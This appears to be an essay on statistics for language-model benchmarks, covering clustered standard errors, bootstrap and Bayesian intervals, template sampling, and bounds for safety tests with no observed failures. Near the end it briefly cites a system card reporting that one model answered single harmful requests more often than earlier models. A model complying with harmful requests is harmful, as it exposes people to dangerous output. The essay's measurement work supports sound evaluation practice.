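The cluster-robust standard error uses the groups in the benchmark to estimate how much groups vary, so its reliability depends mostly on how many groups there are, not on how many items each one has. Suppose the 1,000 items in the running example came from ten templates with 100 fillings each. At a ρ of 0.3, the design effect would be 30.7 and the true standard error 7.6 points, while the naive formula would give 1.4. The evaluator would need the correction more than before, but would have only ten group totals to estimate it from.

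### Too small on average, and unstable

The four-step formula measures each group's deviation from the observed score because the true accuracy is unknown. The observed score is an average of those same groups, so it lies closer to them than the true accuracy does. With C groups of equal size, the estimated variance is on average (C − 1)/C of the true variance, which makes it 10% too small for ten groups. With a single group, the deviations add up to zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero however uncertain the score is.

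Chance variation in the estimate is a bigger problem than this bias. If the true figure is 7.6 points and the templates' averages follow a bell curve, an estimate from ten templates will fall between 3.9 and 10.5 points 95% of the time. With 100 templates, the estimate would usually be within about 14% of the true value. An evaluator whose ten templates happen to have similar averages will report a narrow interval and have no sign that anything is wrong.

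The table shows how often a test at the 5% level would reject a true hypothesis, calculated for equal groups whose averages follow a bell curve. The adjusted version multiplies the variance by C/(C − 1), as statistics packages usually do. The last column gives the multiplier that would make the adjusted version correct.

| Groups | False positives, four steps and 1.96 | False positives, adjusted and 1.96 | Correct multiplier |
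|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.1% | 18.9% | 4.30 |
| 5 | 15.4% | 12.2% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.2% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 7.1% | 6.5% | 2.09 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5.6% | 2.01 |

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller studied the same problem in regressions in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (2008). They warned that with five to thirty groups, standard tests can reject a true null hypothesis too often. In their simulations, standard methods had false-positive rates of around 10%, which bootstrap methods could reduce to the intended 5%.

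### Why no minimum number is safe

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, reject any fixed threshold for how many groups are enough, such as the 42 or 50 that researchers sometimes use. They write that 20 groups can be enough in very favorable cases, while 200 or more can be too few in unfavorable ones. The number needed depends mostly on how much the groups differ from each other, especially in size.

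Suppose one source supplies half of a benchmark's items and 200 small sources supply the rest. A model's true accuracy is 75%, but it gets only 65% on the large source because that source happens to be hard. If it averages 75% on the small ones, its score is 70%, which is 5 points too low. The model's accuracy on the large source is 10 points below its true accuracy but only 5 points below its score, because half of the score comes from that source. With half of the items averaging 5 points below the score, the four steps give a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the score is about two standard errors from the true accuracy.

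If the model had instead got 55% on the large source, the score would be 10 points too low and the standard error about 5 points, again a ratio of two. The ratio stays near the significance threshold whatever the large source is like, so a test would reject the true value close to half the time. MacKinnon and colleagues cite simulations of this situation in which the false-positive rate approached 50% with 201 groups. Adding more small groups raised the rate. They also give a real example. About half of all US incorporations are in Delaware, which distorts studies of corporate law that group companies by state.

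Very small groups do little harm but add little information. By MacKinnon and colleagues' reasoning, a benchmark with five passages that have many questions each and 15 that have only one or two effectively has five groups. Evaluators who publish the number of groups should therefore also publish their sizes.

The standard error for a comparison between types of items can be too small even when all groups are the same size. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model is worse at percentages than at other topics, but only one of 100 templates involves percentages. The estimated gap fits that template's average exactly, so the deviations of its items from the fitted value add up to zero and the template contributes nothing to the standard error. In regressions with this structure, the standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more.

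### Repairs from econometrics

The simplest fix is to replace 1.96 with the multiplier from a t distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution is bell-shaped, with heavier tails than the normal distribution to allow for error in the estimated standard error. For the benchmark with ten templates, the multiplier is 2.26, which widens the interval from ±14.9 to ±17.2 points if the estimated standard error is exactly right. The statistics package Stata has long used this distribution by default. The fix works well if groups are similar in size and their averages roughly follow a bell curve. But it does not help when one source dominates a benchmark with 201 groups, because the multiplier is then 1.97, almost the same as 1.96.

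The bias-reduced estimator CR2 corrects the standard error itself. For a benchmark score, it divides each group's squared total by 1 minus the group's share of the items. With ten equal groups, it divides by 0.9, as the adjustment in the table does. For a source with half of the items, it divides by 0.5, which raises the standard error in the example above from 2.5 to 3.5 points. The correct figure is 5 if sources of that kind typically deviate from the average by 10 points. CR2 gives too low a figure here because its adjustment is designed for items that are independent and equally variable. When items within groups are correlated, CR2 is still right on average if the groups are equal in size, but not if one correlated source dominates.

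A related estimator, CR3, leaves out one group at a time and measures how far the score moves. Leaving out the large source raises the score from 70% to 75%, so CR3 gives a standard error of about 5 points. MacKinnon and colleagues generally prefer CR3, although it can produce too many false positives in extreme cases, and occasionally too few. Some researchers combine CR2 with a t distribution and estimate its degrees of freedom from the data, which often gives a number well below C − 1. MacKinnon and colleagues suggest this combination mainly as a check on other methods.

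Their main recommendation is the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every group in place and changes only the signs of its deviations. To test whether a model's true accuracy could be 70%, for example, a program would do the following:

1. Subtract 70% from every item's score.
2. Toss a coin for each group and, on tails, reverse the signs of all the deviations in it.
3. Calculate the average deviation and divide it by its cluster-robust standard error.
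4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, and count how often the result is further from zero than the one from the real data.

That proportion is the p-value. The 95% interval contains every accuracy that the test does not reject at the 5% level. To compare two models, the evaluator uses item-by-item differences to test whether the true gap is zero.

In the wild bootstrap, every simulated dataset has the same group sizes as the real one, whereas resampling whole groups may draw the largest group three times or not at all. This is one reason the wild bootstrap is usually more accurate. MacKinnon and colleagues advise using it almost always. If its results differ a lot from those of the simpler methods, they suggest trying other methods as well.

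With five groups, though, there are only 32 patterns of signs, and reversing every sign in a pattern gives a result of the same size. If the real data count as one of the patterns, the p-value cannot be lower than 2/32, or about 6%, so no result can be significant at the 5% level. A variant that multiplies each group's deviations by one of six values largely avoids this limit. The wild bootstrap also becomes less accurate as groups become fewer and more uneven. In the percentages example, where only one template is of the type being tested, it almost never finds a difference, whereas the usual standard error leads to finding one too often.

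None of these repairs works when the groups in the sample show no variation. Suppose a model solves either all fillings of a template or none, and it can solve 90% of all possible templates. It has a 35% chance of solving all ten templates in the benchmark. Its score is then 100% and its standard error is zero, so applying a larger multiplier does not widen the interval. The wild bootstrap would reject the true value of 90%, because the test statistic from the actual data is divided by a standard error of zero and becomes infinite. Overall, the t interval would contain the true accuracy only about 65% of the time.

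### A Bayesian model with a success rate for each group

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, propose a Bayesian model for grouped items and test it on simulated benchmarks. They generate the results in four steps:

1. Draw the model's overall accuracy θ, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely.
2. Draw a number d that determines how similar the groups are. It averages 1, and higher values mean more similar groups.
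3. Draw a success rate for each group from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with mean θ and a spread that depends on d.
4. Mark each item right or wrong at random, using its group's success rate.

To analyze a benchmark, they draw many pairs of θ and d in the same way and weight each pair by how well it predicts the number of right answers in each group. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted values of θ. It has a nonzero width even when every answer is right. For example, if the answers within a template are always all right or all wrong, ten perfect templates give an interval from 72% to 99.8%.

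Bowyer and colleagues compared interval methods on 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They tested the Bayesian method, the standard formula and the bootstrap, each with and without an allowance for groups, plus two methods for independent right-or-wrong results. Only the Bayesian method with groups had the right coverage at all sizes. On small benchmarks, the standard formula's intervals missed the true accuracy too often, both without the allowance for groups (naive) and with it (cluster-robust).

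The Bayesian method had an advantage in this comparison because its assumed distributions were exactly those that produced the data. Under those conditions, a 95% Bayesian interval must contain the true value 95% of the time on average, apart from errors in the calculation. Tests that drew the simulated accuracies from a different distribution are more informative. In those tests, the method's coverage was generally no worse than that of the standard formulas and often better, especially on small benchmarks.

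Items within the simulated groups were also more strongly correlated than those in many real benchmarks. In this model ρ equals 1/(1 + d), so its median is 0.59, and only about 10% of the simulated benchmarks have a ρ below 0.3. Miller's figures imply a ρ of 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H. With few groups, the estimate of ρ depends heavily on the prior, which favors high values, so the Bayesian interval would probably be too wide for a benchmark like RACE-H.

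The t multiplier, CR2 and the wild cluster bootstrap are all candidate non-Bayesian methods for grouped data of this kind, although Bowyer and colleagues write that they know of none that is readily available. Their grouped experiment did not include these three, so we don't know how much of the Bayesian method's advantage would remain against a corrected cluster-robust interval.

Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller, who relies on large samples, only about benchmarks with up to a few hundred items, which may have only a few dozen groups. They accept the standard formulas for benchmarks with thousands of items. Miller's three examples have between 250 and 1,045 groups, and even at 250 the t multiplier is only 1.97. Like MacKinnon and colleagues, Bowyer and colleagues decline to name an exact cutoff. They argue that evaluators may as well use a Bayesian method at every size, since it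 does no worse on large benchmarks and takes almost no computation compared with running the models.

Small benchmarks are common where items are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention CUAD, a test of contract understanding whose 510 documents, of 25 types, cost an estimated $2 million to label. Writing several questions about each document is much cheaper than adding documents, so such tests can easily have many items but few source documents.

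### Separating the overall level, groups and items

Bowyer and colleagues' model is a simple hierarchical model, which describes results in layers. It has a success rate for each group but treats all items in a group as equally hard. A fuller version adds an effect for each item:

log-odds of success = overall level + group effect + item effect.

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Effects can be added on this scale without producing a probability below 0 or above 1. An overall level of 1.1 corresponds to a probability of 75%. If a template is harder than average by 1.0, the model's chance of success on a typical filling is 52%. If one filling of that template is easier than the others by 0.5, the model's chance on that filling is 65%.

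In the model, group effects and item effects each follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a spread estimated from the data. If each item has only one run, item effects are hard to distinguish from chance variation, but several runs per item make it possible to estimate both.

The estimate for each group combines its own results with those of the other groups. Statisticians call this partial pooling. In Bowyer and colleagues' version, if overall accuracy is 75% and ρ is 0.3, a template with no right answers in two attempts gets an estimated success rate of 40%. After ten failed attempts and no right answers, the estimate is 14%.

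Converting the overall level back into a percentage gives accuracy on a typical template, not generalized accuracy, which is the average over all templates. An overall level of 1.1 means 75% on a typical template, but if template effects have a standard deviation of 1.5, generalized accuracy is only about 70%. Hard templates lower the average more than easy ones raise it, because no template can exceed 100%.

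The uncertainty included in the interval depends on which effects the statistical model contains. A model with item effects but no group effects treats ten fillings of one template as ten independent draws, so its interval for generalized accuracy will be too narrow for the same reason the naive interval is.

Keller and colleagues used models of this general type to analyze 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual version of MMLU). According to NIST's overview, a mixed model's narrower intervals depend on the model being well specified. The overview describes effects for questions but not for groups of related questions. On a multilingual benchmark, a model without group effects would treat a question and its translations as unrelated, so part of the apparent gain in precision would be false.

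The question effects have other uses. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies, a set of models averaged roughly 83%. Results on the table questions varied more from question to question but were more consistent when the same question was repeated. Repeated runs therefore have a higher ρ on the table questions, so rerunning them adds less information.

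### How much the prior matters

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting Bayesian hierarchical models. These models can include effects for items, subjects and groups of similar questions, but the first worked example has effects only for two domains. In it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The statistical model assumes that all items in a domain are independent and equally hard, although some of the reasoning items come from RACE-H and share passages.

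The resulting intervals, 44% to 49% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, are almost the same as the naive ones. Luettgau and colleagues note that the ordinary standard errors are much narrower than these intervals. This does not show that the hierarchical model found extra uncertainty, because a 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side.

For overall performance, the domains are the groups, and there are only two. Weighting the domains equally gives an estimate of roughly 65%, whereas weighting every item equally would give about 78%. If the claim also covers other domains, the interval has to account for how much domains vary, and two domains provide almost no information about that. The t multiplier for two groups is 12.7, which would make the interval wider than the whole scale from 0% to 100%.

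A Bayesian model still produces a usable interval with few groups because it starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible values chosen before seeing the data. In the worked example, the prior gives only a 5% chance that the standard deviation between domains exceeds 0.2 on the log-odds scale. At 0.2, two domains would typically differ by about 0.3, but coding and reasoning differ by about 1.8. This large difference raises the estimate, but two domains are too few to fully override the prior. By a rough calculation from the published formulas, the most plausible standard deviation is about 0.35, while an estimate from the two domains alone would be about 1.3. With a few dozen domains, the prior would matter much less.

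Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of prior is partly subjective, but they argue that using a prior makes assumptions explicit, so others can criticize them, and that evaluators often know something about how a model will perform. They recommend mildly informative priors and checking, before the analysis, that the prior implies believable results. Bowyer and colleagues prefer to treat all accuracies as equally likely, so that the data determine the interval as far as possible. However, their interval still depends on a prior for how similar the groups are, and with few groups that choice has a large effect on the interval's width.

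An evaluator can check this by refitting the model with priors that allow much smaller and much larger differences between groups. If the interval changes substantially, the benchmark has too few groups to determine the interval's width, and the evaluator should report the results under each prior.

Having few groups also undermines a rule that Luettgau and colleagues give for comparing models. They treat two models as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. But a model tested on five templates might have an interval from 45% to 95%, which would contain almost any competitor's interval, so having less data can make two models count as equivalent. It is safer to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, and to call the models equivalent only if every value in the interval for the gap between them is smaller than that.

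## Choosing how many sources to test

With few groups, even a well-corrected interval is wide. An evaluator who is still planning a benchmark can avoid this by spreading the items over more sources. For a fixed number of items and a positive ρ, more sources always give a more precise score. But adding a source usually takes more work than adding an item from an existing one, because someone has to write and check a new template, while an extra filling needs little more than running and grading.

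### Balancing the cost of sources and items

Let a be the cost of adding a source and b the cost of each item. C sources with m items each then cost C(a + mb), and the variance of the score is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]/C. A fixed budget determines C once the evaluator has chosen m, so the variance is proportional to

(a + mb) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

Multiplying this out gives two terms that depend on m. One, mbρ, grows with m, and the other, a(1 − ρ)/m, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the rule that survey statisticians use to decide how many homes to visit in each village:

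best number of items per source = √[(a/b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If a source costs ten times as much as an item, the best number of items per source is about 2 at ρ = 0.74, 5 at ρ = 0.3 and 16 at ρ = 0.037. At this cost ratio, the 100 templates and 1,000 items in the running example cost as much as 2,000 items alone. The table shows what else the same budget could buy at ρ = 0.3.

| Fillings per template | Templates | Items | Effective sample size | 95% interval at 75% |
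|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | 181 | 181 | ±6.3 |
| 2 | 166 | 332 | 255 | ±5.3 |
| 5 | 133 | 665 | 302 | ±4.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 270 | ±5.2 |
| 50 | 33 | 1,650 | 105 | ±8.3 |

The most precise design has a third fewer items than the original. Fifty fillings per template give the most items but also the widest interval. Precision changes little between two and ten fillings, so a rough estimate of ρ is enough for this decision.

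The best number of fillings per template also depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. In the earlier comparison of two models on the running example, ρ was only 0.08 for the differences between their results. With that ρ and the same cost ratio, the rule gives about 11.

When evaluators run only part of an existing benchmark to save money, a is close to zero because the sources already exist, so they should take as few items from each source as they can.

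### The same 100 problems from fewer templates

Qiu measured how much this choice matters on GSM-Symbolic. A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempted 20 variants of each of the 250 templates, 64 times per variant. Qiu then simulated small evaluations by repeatedly drawing 100 problems and 16 attempts at each, changing only the number of templates the problems came from. Every draw had 40 problems from the main version of the benchmark and 30 from each of the two harder versions, and the score was the average share of successful attempts.

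| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the naive interval | Coverage when resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The score varied more than three times as much with ten templates as with 100, although the number of problems and the mix of difficulty were the same. The naive interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in every row, so its coverage fell to about half with ten templates.

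Qiu warns that with ten templates, differences of 10 points or more between candidate models can be noise. This applies most clearly when each candidate gets its own draw of problems, because differences in problem difficulty then don't cancel out of the comparison. Using few templates would also inflate the uncertainty less with one attempt per problem, because ρ is lower for single attempts than for averages of 16.

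### Predicting the spread before the test

An evaluator who knows ρ can predict these standard deviations without running the evaluation. To test this, Qiu estimated ρ from a pilot based on 15 of the 100 original questions and checked the predictions against templates from the other 85. Across 20 random splits, the median estimate of ρ was 0.74.

The design effect formula then predicts that the standard deviation with ten templates is √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77, times as large as with 100. The measured ratio was 3.52. The prediction was too low because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, and the real supply was small. After the pilot, 85 main templates were left, along with 85 from the first harder version and 40 from the second. A draw of 100 templates used 40, 30 and 30 of these, respectively. Any two draws of 30 from the second harder version's 40 templates share at least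 20, which limits how much their scores can differ.

Sampling theory handles this with a finite-population correction, which multiplies the variance between sources by 1 − t/T when a draw takes t of the T available sources. For the draw of 100 templates, the three factors are 0.53, 0.65 and 0.25, which together remove about half of the variance between templates. A draw of ten templates uses 4, 3 and 3, so the correction removes only about 5%. With the correction, Qiu's predicted ratio was 3.49. The predictions for 20 and 50 templates were equally close, at 2.45 and 1.50 against measured ratios of 2.45 and 1.51.

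The correction belongs in an error bar when the claim is about the score on the whole pool, which was Qiu's target. For a claim about school mathematics in general, the pool is itself a sample of possible templates, so the error bar should include the full variance between templates. The standard error for 100 templates is then about 3.4 points instead of 2.7, and the textbook ratio of 2.77 applies.

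The close agreement is also a median over 20 splits. For ten templates, predictions from single pilots of 15 questions mostly ranged from 11% too low to 16% too high. With six questions, the range was 38% too low to 20% too high. Qiu recommends a pilot of at least 15 sources.

Suppose a team wants the standard deviation of a 100-problem score to be at most 4 points. The predicted standard deviation is 2.6 points with 100 templates, 3.9 with 50, 6.4 with 20 and 9.1 with 10, so the team needs about 50 templates. If it had 20, increasing the problems per template from five to ten would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

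The pilot required 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 that one 100-problem evaluation requires, so running a pilot to plan a single test wastes money. A pilot is worthwhile when a team tests many versions of a model on the same benchmark, and the results for each version can then serve as the pilot for the next.

### Repositories matter less than templates

Developers have already published task-by-task results for many systems on SWE-bench Verified, which can serve as pilot data. Qiu used ten randomly chosen submissions to predict how much the scores of 119 others would vary in tests of 40 tasks. Repositories typically explain only 3% to 4% of the variance, so concentrating the tasks in a few repositories does much less harm than concentrating them on GSM-Symbolic. The standard deviation was 7.1 points with 40 tasks drawn at random from all 500, and 9.0 points with 20 tasks from each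 of two repositories.

The table compares the predicted and measured standard deviations, each as a multiple of the standard deviation for 40 random tasks. The last column shows the coverage of an interval based on resampling the repositories in the test.

| Repositories × tasks | Predicted, with pool correction | Predicted, without it | Measured | Coverage when resampling repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
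| 8 × 5 | 0.96 | 1.24 | 0.96 | 91% |
| 4 × 10 | 1.13 | 1.41 | 1.10 | 82% |
| 2 × 20 | 1.27 | 1.56 | 1.25 | 53% |
| 1 × 40 | 1.24 | 1.56 | 1.16 | 0% |

Leaving out the pool correction makes the predictions about 25% to 35% too high. Only ten of the 12 repositories have at least five tasks, so drawing eight of those ten leaves only a fifth of the variance between repositories. This design is slightly more precise than drawing 40 tasks at random, which may by chance include many tasks from one repository and few from another.

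The last row is a special case because only three repositories have at least 40 tasks. One of them, Sphinx, has just 44, so any two draws of 40 from it are almost the same test.

Three earlier submissions predicted the typical result nearly as well as ten did, but the predictions can be well off for a particular submission. For two repositories, the middle half of submissions had measured ratios from 1.13 to 1.37. Many submissions also share a base model or agent software, so 119 submissions provide less evidence than 119 unrelated systems would.

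Qiu picked repositories with equal probability, so small ones had more influence than they do in the full benchmark, and scores were 3 to 4 points too low on average. Reweighting the results to match the benchmark's mix of difficulty removed most of this bias. It also reduced the standard deviation to about 5.5 points in every design, a larger reduction than any choice of repositories achieved. When ρ is this low, an evaluator should probably prioritize balancing difficulty over choosing the number of repositories.

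### Borrowing ρ from other results

A value of ρ from outside the test can also correct the interval afterwards. Qiu multiplied the width of the naive interval by √[1 + (m − 1)ρ], using the pilot's ρ. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the GSM-Symbolic designs with repeated templates, and to between 94% and 95% on SWE-bench Verified, even with a single repository.

Resampling the groups in the test did much worse. If all 40 tasks come from one repository, every resample contains only that repository, so the interval has no width and never contains the true score. With two repositories, the width depends entirely on the difference between their pass rates. Qiu did not test small-sample corrections, such as larger multipliers, which would have helped with ten templates but cannot work with one repository.

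The pool correction does not belong in this step. The ratio of 3.5 for ten templates is relative to a 100-template draw that was unusually stable because the pool was small, whereas the naive standard error is calculated as if the pool were unlimited. For ten templates, the naive standard error is about 3.4 points. Multiplying it by 2.77 gives 9.4, close to the measured 9.2, but multiplying it by 3.5 would give almost 12.

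The correction's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the borrowed ρ. Because ρ differs so much between SWE-bench submissions, the right multiplier for 40 tasks from one repository could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.0. Qiu's pilot and test on GSM-Symbolic used the same language model, so the results don't show that one model's ρ can correct another's interval.

### Where the prediction fails

The correction did not work for pass@16, a score developers often report, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Concentrating the problems on ten templates raised the standard deviation of this score from 2.3 to 5.7 points. The widened interval covered the true score only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten.

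The pilot may have been too small, since its estimates of ρ for this score ranged from 0 to 0.61 across splits. With 24 questions instead of 15, coverage rose to 88% and 82%. A more basic problem is that sixteen attempts give only one pass@16 result per problem, right or wrong, so the pilot cannot separate luck in the attempts from real differences between variants of a template. Qiu advises evaluators to label such intervals as uncalibrated.

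Related items can also leak between the pilot and the test. Qiu's first analysis did not split the data by original question, so 28 to 37 questions appeared in both. Splitting by original question barely changed the predictions for average success, but coverage for pass@16 with ten templates fell from 80% to 76%. The leak may therefore have made a weak correction look slightly better.

A correct prediction doesn't prove that items share sources, as Qiu showed with MATH-500. The problems in MATH-500 have no recorded sources, so Qiu grouped them into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level. Each simulated test took all the problems from 12 of these combinations. When Qiu treated the combinations as sources, the predicted ratio was 3.14 and the measured ratio was 2.87. Widening the naive interval raised its coverage from 58% to 95%.

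When every test had the same mix of subjects and levels, the naive interval already had 99% coverage. The extra variation that made the correction look successful came from tests that happened to contain more hard problems or more algebra.

### What a report should state

A reader can judge the precision of a benchmark score from the number of items, the number and sizes of the sources, ρ, and the interval and the method used to compute it. For the running example, the report could read: "The model scored 75.0% on 1,000 items from 100 templates, ten per template. The 95% interval is 69.8% to 80.2%, clustered by template (ρ = 0.30)." If ρ came from other models' results, the report should identify them. It should also make clear whether the interval is for benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy.

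The number of sources is useful even without ρ. A reader who knows only that there are 100 equal templates can assume the worst case, ρ = 1, and calculate an interval of ±8.5 points. Reporting ρ as well lets other evaluators plan their own tests.

Publishing every item's result would be better still. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for this mainly as a way to check item quality and whether a benchmark measures the intended ability. Item-level results also help evaluators plan new tests. Qiu could predict the precision of SWE-bench tests at no cost only because earlier developers had published their results task by task.

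### Official guidance in 2026

NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidelines for benchmark evaluations, in January 2026. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that the draft distinguishes two sources of variation, randomness in a model's answers and the hypothetical sampling of test items, and suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results. This distinction matches the one between benchmark and generalized accuracy, but it does not by itself determine whether to treat single items or whole templates as the sampled unit. In the running example, sampling templates instead of items nearly doubles the width of the interval.

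The comment urges NIST to treat several runs of each task as a basic requirement. Its researchers use five runs to find out whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time, which a single run can't show. For estimating average accuracy, though, new tasks are a better use of the budget than repeated runs.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its *Best Practice* guide in July 2026 for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks. The network's members are government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The guide recommends reporting standard errors or intervals, choosing the number of items by power analysis where possible, and preferring diverse items, because this makes shared quirks less likely to affect the results. It gives no advice on calculating an error bar for items that share a source.

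This omission affects several of its recommendations. A power analysis estimates how many items a test needs to reach a given precision. For an interval of ±3 points around a score of 75%, the usual calculation gives 800 items. If the items come in groups of ten with a ρ of 0.3, the evaluator needs about 2,960 items from 296 templates. Miller gives a sample-size formula that accounts for groups, so evaluators could follow the guide's advice without underestimating how many items they need.

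The guide also recommends tuning prompts and settings on different items from those used for the final score. It suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final test. On a templated benchmark, however, the two sets can share every template even if they share no items. Prompts tuned on some fillings of a template may then do unusually well on the others, a leak much like the one in Qiu's first analysis.

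Splitting by template prevents this but leaves fewer templates for the final score. If the evaluator in the running example kept 25 of the 100 templates for the final test, the interval would be ±10.3 points. Taking a quarter of the fillings from every template would give about ±6.5 points, but the score might be too high. According to the guide, the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and a smaller tuning set would be a sensible compromise here.

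In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes gains over Claude Opus 4.8 in agentic coding, computer use and long office tasks. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model responded badly to single harmful requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models". Both claims compare models, so the relevant confidence interval is for the difference between them, with tasks grouped by repository or environment and requests grouped by template. Messing found that the intervals in OpenAI's system cards mostly don't account for the choice of items. METR's reports come closer to what a reader needs because they count and resample task families.

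## Safety tests that find no failures

A developer who tests whether a model helps with harmful requests hopes to find no failures. But if there are none, the results have no variation from which to calculate an error bar. The naive and cluster-robust standard errors are both zero, as they are for a perfect score on ten templates. The evaluator also can't estimate ρ, because there is no variance to divide between and within groups.

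The prompts in a safety test that finds no failures may still be correlated. Llewellyn and colleagues point out that test developers often write safety prompts step by step around one known weakness. A model without that weakness will pass them all.

### The rule of three

An evaluator can still ask how high the true failure rate could be before a clean result becomes implausible. If n prompts are independent and each has a probability p of producing a harmful answer, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit:

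upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 520 prompts the limit is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with a higher failure rate would pass all 520 prompts less than 5% of the time.

The rule comes from medicine, where a small trial may find no serious side effects. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained in 1983 that seeing no events does not mean the risk is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes later uses in emergency medicine and reliability engineering, where engineers often monitor many components that have never failed.

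### Clean results from grouped prompts

Suppose the 520 prompts come from 52 templates with ten prompts each, and the model's true failure rate is 1%. The test will produce 5.2 harmful answers on average, whether or not the prompts are correlated. If the prompts are independent, these failures will be spread over about five templates, and a test with no failures is very unlikely. If they are correlated, the failures will be concentrated in fewer templates, and the test is more likely to include none of the templates that cause failures.

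The beta-binomial model makes this precise. As in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, each template's rate comes from a beta distribution, here with mean p and a spread that depends on ρ. With a = p(1/ρ − 1) and s = 1/ρ − 1, the chance that all m prompts from one template are clean is

(1 − a/s) × (1 − a/(s + 1)) × … × (1 − a/(s + m − 1)).

At p = 1% and ρ = 0.5, a is 0.01 and s is 1. The first prompt has a 1% chance of failing. If it is clean, the second has a 0.5% chance, and after nine clean prompts the tenth has a 0.1% chance. Each clean answer makes it more likely that the template is harmless to this model, so the next prompt is less likely to fail. The probability that all ten prompts are clean is 0.971, and the probability that all 52 templates are clean is 0.971⁵², or 22%.

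The table gives the results for other values of ρ. The fourth column shows the result of putting the effective sample size into the formula for independent prompts. The last column is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures.

| ρ | Templates with a failure, on average | Chance of a clean result | Chance from effective sample size | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
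| 0 | 5.0 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 2.6% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 10% | 24% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 22% | 39% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 59% | 59% | 5.6% |

The effective sample size is accurate when prompts from the same template are uncorrelated or perfectly correlated, but it is well off in between. This is because a result with no failures depends only on whether any of a template's prompts fail, not on how many fail together.

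The beta distribution is an assumption. Suppose instead that 2% of templates produce harmful answers half the time and the rest never do. The failure rate is still 1% and ρ is still about 0.5, but the chance of a clean result is 35% instead of 22%. A clean result does not show which description is right.

If the templates are independent, applying the rule of three to templates instead of prompts gives a safe upper limit on the failure rate, here 5.6%. This limit holds for any value of ρ and any distribution of failure rates. A model can't pass all ten prompts from a template more often than it passes a single one, so the chance of a clean result is at most (1 − p)⁵².

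Adding prompts from the same 52 templates does not lower the safe limit. With 100 prompts per template, or 5,200 in all, that limit would still be 5.6%. The beta-binomial limit at ρ = 0.5 would be 1.1%, and the rule of three would give 0.06% if the evaluator treated every prompt as independent. Using 520 templates with one prompt from each would lower the limit to 0.57% without any assumption about ρ.

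### What a clean result can show at each harm rate

Kaur argues that safety benchmarks are informative about common harms and nearly uninformative about rare ones, and calculates where the change occurs. The table shows some of the results for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. All the figures assume that the prompts are independent. The last column gives the number of prompts without a failure needed to make each failure rate ten times less likely, relative to half that rate, than before the test.

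| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts find nothing | Prompts needed to reduce that chance to 5% | Prompts needed for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Correlation raises all of these requirements. At a true rate of 1%, with ten prompts per template and a ρ of 0.5, the evaluator would need about 1,020 prompts instead of 299.

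Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. For failure rates below about 0.0014%, or one in 70,000, even 100,000 answers without a failure would shift the odds by less than a factor of two. Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks in such cases and rely on other kinds of evidence.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. Suppose an evaluator considers failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% equally likely. A clean result on 520 prompts lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44%, while one failure raises it to 61%. For rare harms, then, one failure is more informative than a clean result.

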